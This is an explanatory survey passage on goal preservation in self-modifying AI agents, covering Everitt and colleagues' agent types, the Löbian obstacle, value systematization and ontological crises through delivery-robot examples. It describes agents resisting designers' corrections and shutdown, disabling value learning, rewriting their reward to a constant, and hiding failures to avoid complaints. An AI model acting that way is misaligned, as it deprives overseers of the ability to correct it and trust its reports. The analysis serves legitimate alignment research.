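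The original poster found this as puzzling as Omohundro's claim. Another participant took Yudkowsky to mean an AI that has goals from the start but does not yet understand itself well enough to keep them stable. On that reading, the AI may lose some of its original values before it can protect any. If the chess robot's goal drifts from winning to avoiding defeat during the haphazard period, it will later preserve the goal of avoiding defeat.

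Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a similar view of how preferences develop. According to *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the website that accompanies their book, an AI will use its current preferences to guide its future ones. If its preferences start out alien to humans, they will very likely end up alien too. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people sometimes change apparently final goals after hearing an argument, but they do not expect this to lead AIs to adopt human goals.

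An AI's values will freeze only if it can guarantee that new versions of itself will keep them. A proof that a new version runs faster and never crashes would not rule out a change in its goals. If the new version is an exact copy, a guarantee that the two programs are identical is enough. If the AI is redesigning how it makes decisions, it needs a guarantee about the goal itself, which requires a statement of the goal. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore relies on explicit goals in the case where Omohundro's argument is strongest. The prediction also assumes that the AI would always want to keep its goals, but Omohundro described unusual cases in which an agent would not.

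### Which systems need explicit goals

Omohundro's argument still supports a conditional claim. A system needs an explicit goal if it chooses its own modifications to serve that goal, it can't judge the resulting changes in its behaviour by comparing them with its old behaviour, and no person or outside test can judge the result for it.

The claim does not apply to the blue-shooting robot, because that robot does not choose updates for the sake of any goal. It also does not apply to the chess robot while it is only moving to a faster processor or compressing its data. It does apply when the chess robot redesigns how it chooses moves and has no one else to count the wins. Even then, the claim is about what the robot needs to preserve its goal reliably. A robot that failed to notice this need could go ahead with the redesign and either lose its goal or keep it by luck.

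The goal also need not be a utility function, the form Omohundro predicted. If the robot only ever plays chess, the instruction "prefer the version that wins more games" is enough to compare two designs. It needs numerical utilities only if it also has to weigh checkers against chess. The statement doesn't have to be legible to people either, as long as the component that checks modifications can read it. That component will preserve whatever the statement specifies, so a robot that wrote "increase the number in the register of wins" would protect the wrong goal through every later redesign.

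## When an agent keeps the utility function it has

Omohundro expected a system that stores its goal as an explicit utility function to protect that function, since future versions that share its goal are more likely to achieve it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. They found that two agents with the same utility function can treat it very differently, depending on how they use it to evaluate possible futures.

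### An agent that can rewrite its goal at any step

In the model, an agent acts at each step t, and its environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes next, such as a signature on a delivery form. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over all future steps, multiplying each number by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay, so later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 the step after.

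To let the agent modify itself, Everitt and colleagues gave every action two parts:

aₜ = (world action, uₜ₊₁)

The world action affects the environment, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. An agent that keeps its current utility function picks uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. The agent's next version will use the chosen function to select actions.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the text interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value Q of an action. Everitt and colleagues compared three calculations:

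Hedonistic: Q = E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) | present policy chooses ]
Ignorant: Q = E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | present policy chooses ]
Realistic: Q = E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | future policies choose ]

The sum runs over every step k from the present onwards, hₖ is the history up to that step, and E is the average over what the agent expects to happen. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present function, but the ignorant agent assumes its present policy will choose all its future actions, while the realistic agent recognizes that a rewrite would change them.

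### Ten deliveries or a perfect score

Consider a delivery robot whose utility function gives 0.01 for each parcel it delivers in a day, up to a maximum of 1. One morning it can leave the function alone and deliver 10 parcels, or rewrite the function so that it always returns 1. The rewrite takes no time, but afterwards the robot has no reason to deliver anything and makes no deliveries. For that one day, the three versions of the robot calculate:

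| Agent | Keep the function | Rewrite it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 0 × 0.01 = 0 | Keeps |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its utility function because it scores the idle day with the new function. It would make the same choice even if it correctly predicted that it would deliver nothing afterwards. The advantage of rewriting grows over a longer period. With γ at 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while ten parcels a day add up to only 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can exceed a total of 1 / (1 − γ), so rewriting is always an optimal choice for a hedonistic agent, whatever its original function rewarded. In the worst case they describe, the agent afterwards cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect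 score, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shut it down.

The ignorant robot expects to deliver ten parcels either way, so it values both options equally. Everitt and colleagues prove that two policies which differ only in how they modify the agent always have the same value for an ignorant agent. It could therefore damage itself by accident, and a small reward would be enough to make it accept a damaging change. Suppose a customer agrees to take one extra parcel if the robot installs the rewrite. The ignorant robot values this at 0.11, accepts, and delivers one parcel that day.

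The realistic robot would value the same bribe at 0.01 and refuse it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally, as judged by its original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would respond badly to some percept. Because the agent gives that percept a probability above zero, the bad response makes the new policy worth less than the old one, and the agent rejects it. The proof covers only situations the agent can reach through its own choices, so the robot might adopt a policy that responds terribly to a street it will never choose to enter.

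A realistic agent can still modify itself, for example by switching to faster code that chooses equally good actions. Its designers do not need to penalize self-modification, and such a penalty might also prevent useful changes.

All three robots begin with the same utility function, stored in the same way. An engineer who read only the function could not tell which robot would discard it, because the robots differ in the routine that applies it. To keep an explicit goal, a system must therefore judge the future by that goal and predict what its successors will do.

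### What the theorem assumes

The theorem about realistic agents depends on several assumptions that real systems do not meet. The agent must know what each possible modification would do, which Everitt and colleagues describe as the next assumption to relax. It must also start with an optimal policy, which requires evaluating every possible future correctly.

Another assumption is "modification independence": the agent's utility and what it expects to observe depend on its world actions and percepts, but not on which modifications it makes. The agent therefore doesn't care about its own code for its own sake, and the world doesn't respond to that code. The model also leaves out changes that other people make to the agent.

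Many designs don't calculate value in the realistic way. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise the utility they receive at each step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to rewrite their utility functions. They also expect that designers who assume an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself will build ignorant agents. However, in their model, an ordinary learning algorithm doesn't count as self-modifying just because its behaviour changes. A robot that learns to avoid the high street after a week of traffic jams may be following the same policy throughout, because that policy already specified how to respond to such a week.

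Some designs conflict with the theorem because they rely on the agent accepting changes that its present utility function counts as losses. One example is an agent that updates its utility function as it learns what to value. Suppose the delivery robot starts out valuing only deliveries and is supposed to learn that people also value quiet streets at night. A realistic robot would foresee that learning this will reduce its deliveries, and would prefer to switch off the learning. For the same reason, it would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function. It might also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar routes at random, since random choices usually lower its expected utility.

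The theorem doesn't cover present-day language models, which have no known stored utility function. Systems that revise their own improvement procedure raise another difficulty. In the theorem, the standard for judging modifications never changes, but Pu and colleagues warn that revising the improvement procedure can invalidate earlier verification.

### Rewrites that need a proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result. In his version a policy π responds to a history h with an action a′ and the policy π′ to use next, and its value is:

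v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

The utility function u stays the same however often the policy changes, so the agent judges all its later versions by its present goal. At each history, the agent picks the action and next policy with the highest value, and it keeps its present policy unless an alternative is strictly better. Hibbard proved that such an agent never replaces its policy. It would switch only to a policy that did better at some later history, but it already makes the best available choice at every history.

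Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result would hold even for ignorant agents. The ignorant delivery robot values both options at 0.1, so a rule against changing without a strict improvement would make it keep its utility function. But only the rule would prevent the change, and the customer's extra parcel would make the change a strict improvement, which the rule permits. Everitt and colleagues' own theorem does not need the rule, because a realistic agent makes only harmless changes however it breaks ties.

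The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, also requires a strict improvement. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Hibbard notes that the machine judges a rewrite by its present utility function, even when the rewrite would replace that function. A delivery robot built this way could adopt a function that always returns 1 only if it proved that doing so would lead to more deliveries. The change would not increase deliveries, so the robot could find such a proof only if it started from false assumptions.

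This is close to what Omohundro wanted from an explicit goal. The goal gives the robot a precise statement to prove about each proposed successor. Proving it becomes much harder when the successor also makes decisions by searching for proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent usually builds a more capable successor to find actions the agent could not find itself, so it can't check those actions one by one beforehand. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, studies how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. A natural approach is to argue from the successor's design. If the successor acts only when it has proved that an action will achieve the goal, then its actions should achieve the goal.

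Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that the most straightforward version of this argument fails. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The argument fails because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Let G be the goal that every parcel arrives, and let T be the formal system the agent reasons in, with fixed axioms and rules of proof. The notation □φ means "T proves φ".

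1. The agent takes an action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G", which we can shorten to b → G.
2. It considers building a successor that uses the same rule and the same system T.
3. It can prove that if the successor does b, the successor must have found a proof, so □(b → G).
4. To approve the successor, it needs to conclude that b → G is true, not only that T proves it. It therefore needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
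5. It needs this for every action the successor might take, because it does not know which one the successor will choose.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So the agent can complete step 4 only for actions that it could already prove would achieve the goal. It can't approve the successor's unknown future actions in general, although that was the purpose of the argument.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Roughly, ψ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ", or in symbols:

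ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)

The sentence ψ means □ψ → φ. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ. T can also check the proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ, and therefore φ. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. If T also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □ψ → φ, which is ψ. T therefore proves □ψ as well, and φ follows.

The agent can't solve this problem by adding the assumption that T's proofs are always right. If T contained □φ → φ for every φ, it would contain □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T would prove 0 = 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem once they allow self-referring sentences. These logics assume, for example, that whatever an agent knows is true. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics, so these models are unsuitable for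 agents that reason about their own reasoning.

The obstacle limits what the agent can prove, but it does not show that the successor is dangerous or that T is unreliable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the modification. An exact copy of the delivery robot still has the goal, even though the robot can't prove in this general way that the copy's future actions will achieve it. The robot can't prove that about its own future actions either.

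A redesign is a more serious problem because the robot can't rely on the two programs being identical. Yudkowsky's prediction of frozen values depends on overcoming the obstacle in this case, at least if the guarantee has to be a proof.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest way around it is to build a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₁ be a system T₀ with the added assumption that T₀ is sound, and build T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The chain ends after three successors, and each can prove less than the agent before it. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two constructions that avoid this decline. Each gives an infinite sequence of agents that can justify activating their successors, and what the agents can prove never falls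 below a level set at the start.

The agent can also limit what its successor does. If the successor only searches for proofs, the original agent can check each proof and carry out the action itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests that a self-modifying system could apply this idea by restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The delivery robot might redesign its route planner but leave its proof checker alone. This would work only while the robot couldn't bypass the restriction, and Omohundro doubted that designers could enforce such rules.

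In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a system attach a proof to every change it makes to itself, so that people can prove properties of the system even as its code changes. A robot could prove that a new route planner never exceeds the speed limit without proving that its whole system of reasoning is sound. But obeying the speed limit is a much narrower property than serving the robot's goal.

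Other researchers change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a defensible account of knowledge and belief. An agent could also give up certainty and reason with probabilities, so that it can be 99% confident in its successor without proving that the successor is sound.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents. Avoiding the obstacle does not guarantee that they will approve similar successors, and Armstrong did not prove that they would. Demski and colleagues sketch results showing such approval for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

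*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* assumes that an agent knows what it will choose later, but allows this knowledge to be slightly wrong. It finds that an error in this assumption adds at most the same amount to the error in the result, so an error of 0.02 adds at most 0.02. This is encouraging for agents with imperfect foresight, though it does not guarantee that they will approve their successors.

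### When changing the function serves it

An agent that judges everything by its present utility function may still have a reason to change it. Omohundro described three such cases. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) summarises them and then develops the third.

An agent may rewrite its utility function because it has a preference about the function's form, in which case the change directly gives it something it values. It may also do so because storing the function takes up substantial resources. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants one outcome if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, it could delete the unused half of its function to save memory. An agent may also get better treatment from others by changing its function and letting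 them see the change. For example, it might add a desire for revenge to deter attacks.

None of these cases contradicts the theorem about realistic agents. In the first, the agent's utility depends on its own code, and in the other two, what happens in the world depends on that code. Modification independence rules out both kinds of dependence. Hibbard also assumed that the environment could not read the agent's program, which excludes any case where another agent reads the program and responds to it.

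Miller and colleagues argue that most cases of this kind meet three conditions. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes to a new one, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. Suppose the delivery robot wants to borrow a shopkeeper's van. It will make 10 deliveries without the van, but could make 25 if it borrowed the van and returned it on time, or 30 if it kept it. The shopkeeper will lend the van only if she expects to get it back. She can see that the robot values only deliveries, so she expects it to keep the van and refuses.

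Now the robot adds a penalty worth 8 deliveries for breaking a promise, and lets the shopkeeper inspect its code. Keeping the van would be worth 30 − 8 = 22, which is less than the 25 for returning it. The shopkeeper lends the van, and the robot returns it and makes 25 deliveries. This is better by its original function than the 10 it would have made without the change.

The robot also has no reason to delete the penalty once it has the van. It now judges its options by the new function, under which deleting the penalty to keep the van would still count as breaking a promise. The preservation argument therefore now applies to the changed function.

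The shopkeeper still has to believe that the change is real. Miller and colleagues note that an agent's reputation is harder to rely on if the agent can rewrite its own goals. This gives a system a reason to make its values readable to other agents as well as to itself. In their fictional example, an AI rewrites its code so that people can understand its goals more easily, and later searches itself for a hidden mechanism that would restore its old goals.

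How much an agent changes its utility function should depend on how powerful it is relative to others. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everyone around it to keep its function, because it doesn't need to win anyone's trust. An AI with a few powerful rivals would make some changes. An AI with many equal competitors, where a small disadvantage could be fatal, might give up almost all of its original goal for one that helps it survive.

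If an agent would rather raise the number in its memory than do what the number was supposed to measure, they conclude that its goal was the number all along. They therefore do not count rewriting the utility function to a constant maximum score as another exception. On this reading, the hedonistic delivery robot never had the goal of delivering parcels, although its stored function referred only to delivering them.

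### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Everitt and colleagues prove what a realistic agent would do, but not that a rational agent has to be realistic. Philosophers have questioned whether instrumental rationality, which requires an agent to take the means to its ends, also requires it to keep those ends.

Suppose the delivery robot gives up its goal at noon. In the morning it wants to deliver parcels and delivers five. In the afternoon it delivers none, but it no longer wants to. The timing problem is that it is hard to find a moment when the robot has a goal and fails to pursue it.

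A natural reply is that the robot still has its goal when it chooses to rewrite its utility function. It can foresee that the rewrite will make it miss the afternoon's five deliveries, just as driving over broken glass would. If it is irrational for a robot that values those deliveries to drive over the glass, it is also irrational for it to choose the rewrite.

This reply works if the robot chooses to give up the goal. But people often lose interest in a goal without deciding to, and someone who no longer wants to learn the piano isn't irrational for failing to practise. A robot that lost its goal this way would not have made a bad choice at any point, although it might earlier have had a reason to guard against the loss.

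Whether an agent keeps its utility function also depends on whether the goal matters only while the agent wants it. A person who wants to eat when hungry, for example, has no reason to stay hungry. Similarly, suppose the robot's function only subtracts a point for each parcel the robot wants to deliver but doesn't. The robot could then avoid every loss by ceasing to want any deliveries. The original function is different because it counts the afternoon's deliveries whether or not the robot still cares about them by then.

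Goal preservation therefore doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone. It does follow if the agent's goal extends to times after a possible rewrite and the agent uses that goal to evaluate the rewrite, as it would any other action. A designer who writes the agent's value calculation can build in both conditions, but a developer who trains a neural network doesn't write that calculation and would have to test whether the network behaves like a realistic agent, a hedonistic one or neither.

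## How an explicit statement can fail to preserve a value

Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would write its goals down to protect them. This helps only if the statement is correct, and a system that begins with implicit values can make mistakes when working out what they are. Even a correct statement can later fail to preserve the values if the system adopts a new model of the world in which the statement's terms no longer refer to anything.

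### One record, many goals

Suppose a delivery robot has no stored goal, only a set of rules that its designers tuned by trial and error. Before it redesigns how it plans trips, it needs to state what the old rules were for. It looks back over 100 deliveries. Each time, it took a motorway instead of a back road that was slower and full of potholes that tended to break things.

"Value speed" predicts all 100 choices, and so does "value intact parcels". Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two statements once the robot has seen the record:

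P(speed | record) / P(intact | record) = [P(record | speed) / P(record | intact)] × [P(speed) / P(intact)]

Both statements predict the record perfectly, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds are the same as before the robot looked. Another 10,000 deliveries on the same two roads would not change the odds.

The robot writes down "value speed", and its redesign includes a more powerful motor. It can now finish a trip in 20 minutes, breaking 30% of its parcels, or in 40 minutes, breaking 1%. The statement it wrote favours the 20-minute trip, whereas the one it rejected favours the 40-minute trip.

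Many compromises between the two also fit the record. Suppose a trip loses 1 point for each minute it takes and k points for each parcel it breaks. The faster trip saves 20 minutes and breaks 0.29 more parcels on average, so it scores better when 20 > 0.29k, which means k is below about 69. The motorway used to be both faster and less likely to break parcels, so the old choices are consistent with any positive k.

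They are also consistent with a mere habit of taking motorways. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that values are hard to distinguish from other signals when they are represented as utility functions, preference orderings or unstructured text.

The robot could learn more by running its old rules in a simulation where the faster trip breaks parcels. If one of the rules makes it slow down when the cargo shakes, it will choose the slower trip, which is evidence that it valued intact parcels. But if the rules only rank roads by surface quality, they don't cover dangerous speeds on smooth roads. In that case neither statement describes the old robot correctly, and someone has to decide what the new one should value.

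If the robot's successor is a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense, it will keep "value speed" through later redesigns and resist a repair that would make it drive more gently.

### Turning many values into one

Most systems have more than one disposition to summarise. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can learn to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. The process trades simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving the agent's existing values and goals. Utilitarians care far more about simplicity, so they accept conclusions that most people reject.

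Suppose the delivery robot slows down on corners, phones customers when it is late and reports any parcel it drops. The statement "Keep customers happy" roughly covers these habits. "Avoid complaints" is easier to measure and covers the first two, but it gives the robot a reason to stop reporting dropped parcels, because customers can't complain about damage they never discover.

Ngo worries about changes like this in much more capable systems. An AI that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might systematise those values into the goal of getting high reward. Systematisation could also turn out well, for example if an AI that values obedience and human morality came to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. Ngo is concerned that the result is hard to predict or detect.

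A commenter on the post, Thane, asked why an agent would do this. Thane argued that if an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, discovering a simpler principle W behind them gives it no reason to value W instead. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but it would keep checking that its plans served X, Y and Z. Thane suggested that people who seem to systematise their values have forgotten that the broader value began as a shortcut.

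Ngo replied that the original values often give no answer when they conflict. Someone with one rule against lying and another against causing harm may have no procedure for cases where telling the truth would cause harm. Systematising provides a procedure, but may change the rules a great deal. Thane thought such a person could be modelled as adding up two utility functions, since people do eventually choose. Ngo objected that the sum depends on free parameters, and that the choice is very sensitive to them when the rules conflict. The delivery robot has this problem with k, which its past choices barely constrain.

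Another commenter pointed out that a mind can settle conflicts one at a time, by adding a special case whenever two rules clash. Chess experts seem to learn this way, and their rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as they improve. A self-modifying system could do the same, and write down a long list of exceptions instead of a principle.

Thane's agent is safe only while it still has X, Y and Z to check against. A robot that deletes its old rules after the redesign has only the statement left. If it keeps them, it can compare the new program's choices with those the old rules would make, but the old rules will be least useful in the new situations that the redesign makes possible. Ngo's argument is therefore more convincing for a system undergoing a major redesign than for one that is only thinking about its values. He accepts that the idea is very speculative and expects early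 advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because neural networks have more room than brains and less need to simplify.

Having to state its values explicitly could push a system towards simpler ones. One commenter suggested that people simplify their values because they want to reason about them explicitly, and human symbolic reasoning can handle only limited complexity. Ngo imagines a training scheme that rewards AIs for accurately describing their intentions before they start a task. The AIs might learn to favour intentions that they can describe and justify quickly. Training a model this way to make its values legible would also change those values.

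Values can become narrower too. Ngo gives the example of an AI that values acquiring resources and then goes through fine-tuning in which money is the only resource available. "Acquire money" earns as much reward as "acquire resources", so if "acquire money" is simpler, it may be the only value left at the end.

### When people state their reasons

There is some evidence that people's preferences shift when they try to explain them. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of a control group.

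Wilson and Schooler proposed a different explanation for each kind of introspection. Analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose. Rating many attributes can make the options look more alike. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, psychologists at New York University, illustrate the first effect with someone who reads restaurant reviews because a friend wants the choice explained, and ends up relying on details that stand out but don't matter.

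The studies do not directly show that introspection made people lose track of their own values, because a student who disagrees with a jam expert may still be right about which jam tastes better to them. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons need not be harmful, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. They still suggest that the change can have bad consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences on their own.

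A self-modifying program may not have the same weakness, since it can inspect its own code in a way that people can't inspect their brains. But it could make a similar mistake if some of its dispositions are easier to state than others. The delivery robot's log records every journey time but perhaps not how gently the robot set down each parcel, so a statement based on the log would probably be about time.

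### Replacing curiosity with a calculation

A system might also understand one of its dispositions correctly and decide to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares's website If Anyone Builds It uses curiosity as an example. Curiosity leads people to explore without first calculating how much the new information is worth. An AI that had a similar impulse but no fondness for it might conclude that it no longer needed the impulse and do the calculation instead.

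Suppose the delivery robot likes to try unfamiliar streets. Trying a new street takes an extra 10 minutes and has a 20% chance of saving the robot 2 minutes a day from then on. If the robot will work in this town for another 30 days, the expected saving is 0.2 × 2 × 30 = 12 minutes, so the detour is worthwhile. With 20 days left, the expected saving is only 8 minutes, so the usual route is better. A curious robot would explore the street in either case. If it replaced its curiosity with this calculation, it would explore only when it expected to save time.

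*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the same website, argues more generally that an AI will correct whatever it currently counts as a flaw. So the robot would replace its curiosity only if it valued exploring solely for its results. If it also enjoyed exploring for its own sake, losing the impulse would be bad by its own standards.

Yudkowsky and Soares's description of people gives some reason to think an AI could become attached to such an impulse. They point out that someone who has driven the same route to the grocery store a hundred times may grow fond of the drive, even though its original purpose was only to buy food. If training mixes up means and ends in a similar way, an AI might come to value curiosity itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to relate to their own workings very differently than people do, and they have no experiment that settles the question.

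Calculating the value of looking may also be a poor substitute for curiosity. The robot has to estimate what it might find, and it may have no basis for an estimate in a part of town it has never seen. In that case, it could have good reason to keep its curiosity even if it cared only about saving time.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the outcome could depend on accidents. They know people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had at around age six, and who doubt they would have had it on another day. Similarly, a delivery robot that reviewed its goals just after a week of complaints about lateness might write down something different than it would have a month later.

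### Does a capable mind need one fixed goal?

*wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) objects to the assumption that advanced AIs will have a single fixed goal. A "wrapper-mind" is a mind whose abilities all serve such a goal. Human values don't seem to work like this. People come to love things they had never heard of, and some lose their faith and later recover it. In nostalgebraist's view, values have to be open to revision because caring about a thing means caring about something on one's map of the world, and the map can change.

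If this is right, writing a value down as a fixed goal can change it, even if the statement describes the value perfectly at the time. Suppose the old delivery robot would take a quieter route when residents gave it a good reason. A successor built only to maximise intact deliveries is no longer open to such reasons.

Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments that the important question is whether minds without fixed goals will build or become minds with fixed goals ("wrapper-minds"). He thinks there are standard reasons to expect this, since wrapper-minds are the best at achieving goals. For instance, a robot that valued speed on weekdays and intact parcels at weekends might waste effort installing a powerful motor every Monday and removing it every Saturday.

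Like Omohundro's example of an agent that drives in circles between three cities, this gives a system a reason to make its goals consistent, but not necessarily to store a single goal. The commenter TurnTrout doubted that consistent decisions imply a wrapper-mind, and said that nobody had observed a network with one goal active in every situation. Researchers have also measured inconsistencies in the preferences of current language models. Another commenter, interstice, suggested that a civilisation of human-like AIs might, through bargaining, make decisions as if it were pursuing one goal, even though nothing inside it was organised that way.

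A goal can change without being open to good arguments. Donald Hobson imagined an AI that maximises paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and then maximises staples. Its goal changes in response to what it observes, but nobody could persuade it of anything. To preserve a value that is open to good arguments, a system would have to preserve the way it responds to arguments, which is probably much harder to write down than its current goal.

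A commenter called Darcey described an AI that is instructed to maximise paperclips but has to learn from people what a paperclip is. It might learn that people use paperclips to hold sheets of paper together, and conclude that both people and paper need to go on existing. Darcey considered this a terrible design, because people could redirect the AI just by calling something else a paperclip. The AI would then make different things even though its instruction had not changed.

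### When the model of the world changes

Ngo and Thane discussed a similar problem. Thane imagined an agent that wants a certain gear to turn once a minute, and argued that learning what the gear does in a larger machine gives the agent no reason to want anything else. Ngo pointed out that the gear might repair itself by constantly replacing its atoms. It would then be unclear what counts as the same gear, whereas "the gear that moves the piston" might still be easy to identify. Thane regarded this as a separate problem, which alignment researchers call an ontological crisis.

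The term "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of its environment, including the states and objects the model distinguishes. De Blanc describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms, in which case the function would have nothing to apply to.

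One way to avoid this is to define the utility function over the agent's inputs, which do not depend on its model. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the reward it receives as input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want an agent to change the world. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

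He proposes translating the utility function into the new ontology instead. His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. A matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other when the agent takes action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

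The translation is a function φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old states. The agent scores a new state s by averaging the utilities of the old states r:

New utility of s = Σ φ(r | s) × old utility of r

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a function φ⁻¹ from the old states to the new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. The two functions should allow each model to simulate the other. For example, the agent could take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there and translate the prediction back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The models should also agree about sensor readings. The best pair of functions minimises:

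Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they are identical. This version follows de Blanc's verbal description because his printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term that makes the matrices the wrong size.

### Four places or five

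De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a search program ten times from random starting points, and it found several solutions that no small change could improve. The best one translated the locations like this:

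| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

Even the best translation is imprecise in the middle. Suppose the agent moves right from location 3 of the five, which takes it to location 4. If it predicts the result by way of the old model, it gives location 4 a probability of only 36%, and the right end 50%, because the old model has too few locations to do better. When the middle location of the five is translated to the old model and back, it comes back as itself only 28% of the time. De Blanc's claim that this round trip nearly recovers a state is therefore true of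 the ends but not of the middle location.

The agent's goal also made the test easy, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. Suppose its goal had been to stand at location 3 of the original four. De Blanc's translation would give new location 4 a utility of 1 and new location 3 a utility of 0.496. But old location 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, new location 3 fits the first description and new location 4 fits the second. The old utility function doesn't determine which one the agent should prefer, just as the delivery robot's record didn't determine whether to prefer speed or intact parcels.

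The same question can arise when a more detailed model divides an old state in two. Suppose the robot's model has a single state, "delivered", for any parcel that someone has signed for. A better model has separate states for the customer's signature and a thief's. If both new states translate to "delivered", both receive full utility, although the designers would have wanted only the customer's signature to count.

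De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and it doesn't cover continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. He hoped the paper would lead others to develop better solutions.

### Concepts that carry over

Newer research looks for concepts that are sure to have a translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine: two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about some observations but may use different latent variables (quantities an agent infers but does not observe) to explain them. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable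 is a function of Bob's, whatever model he uses.

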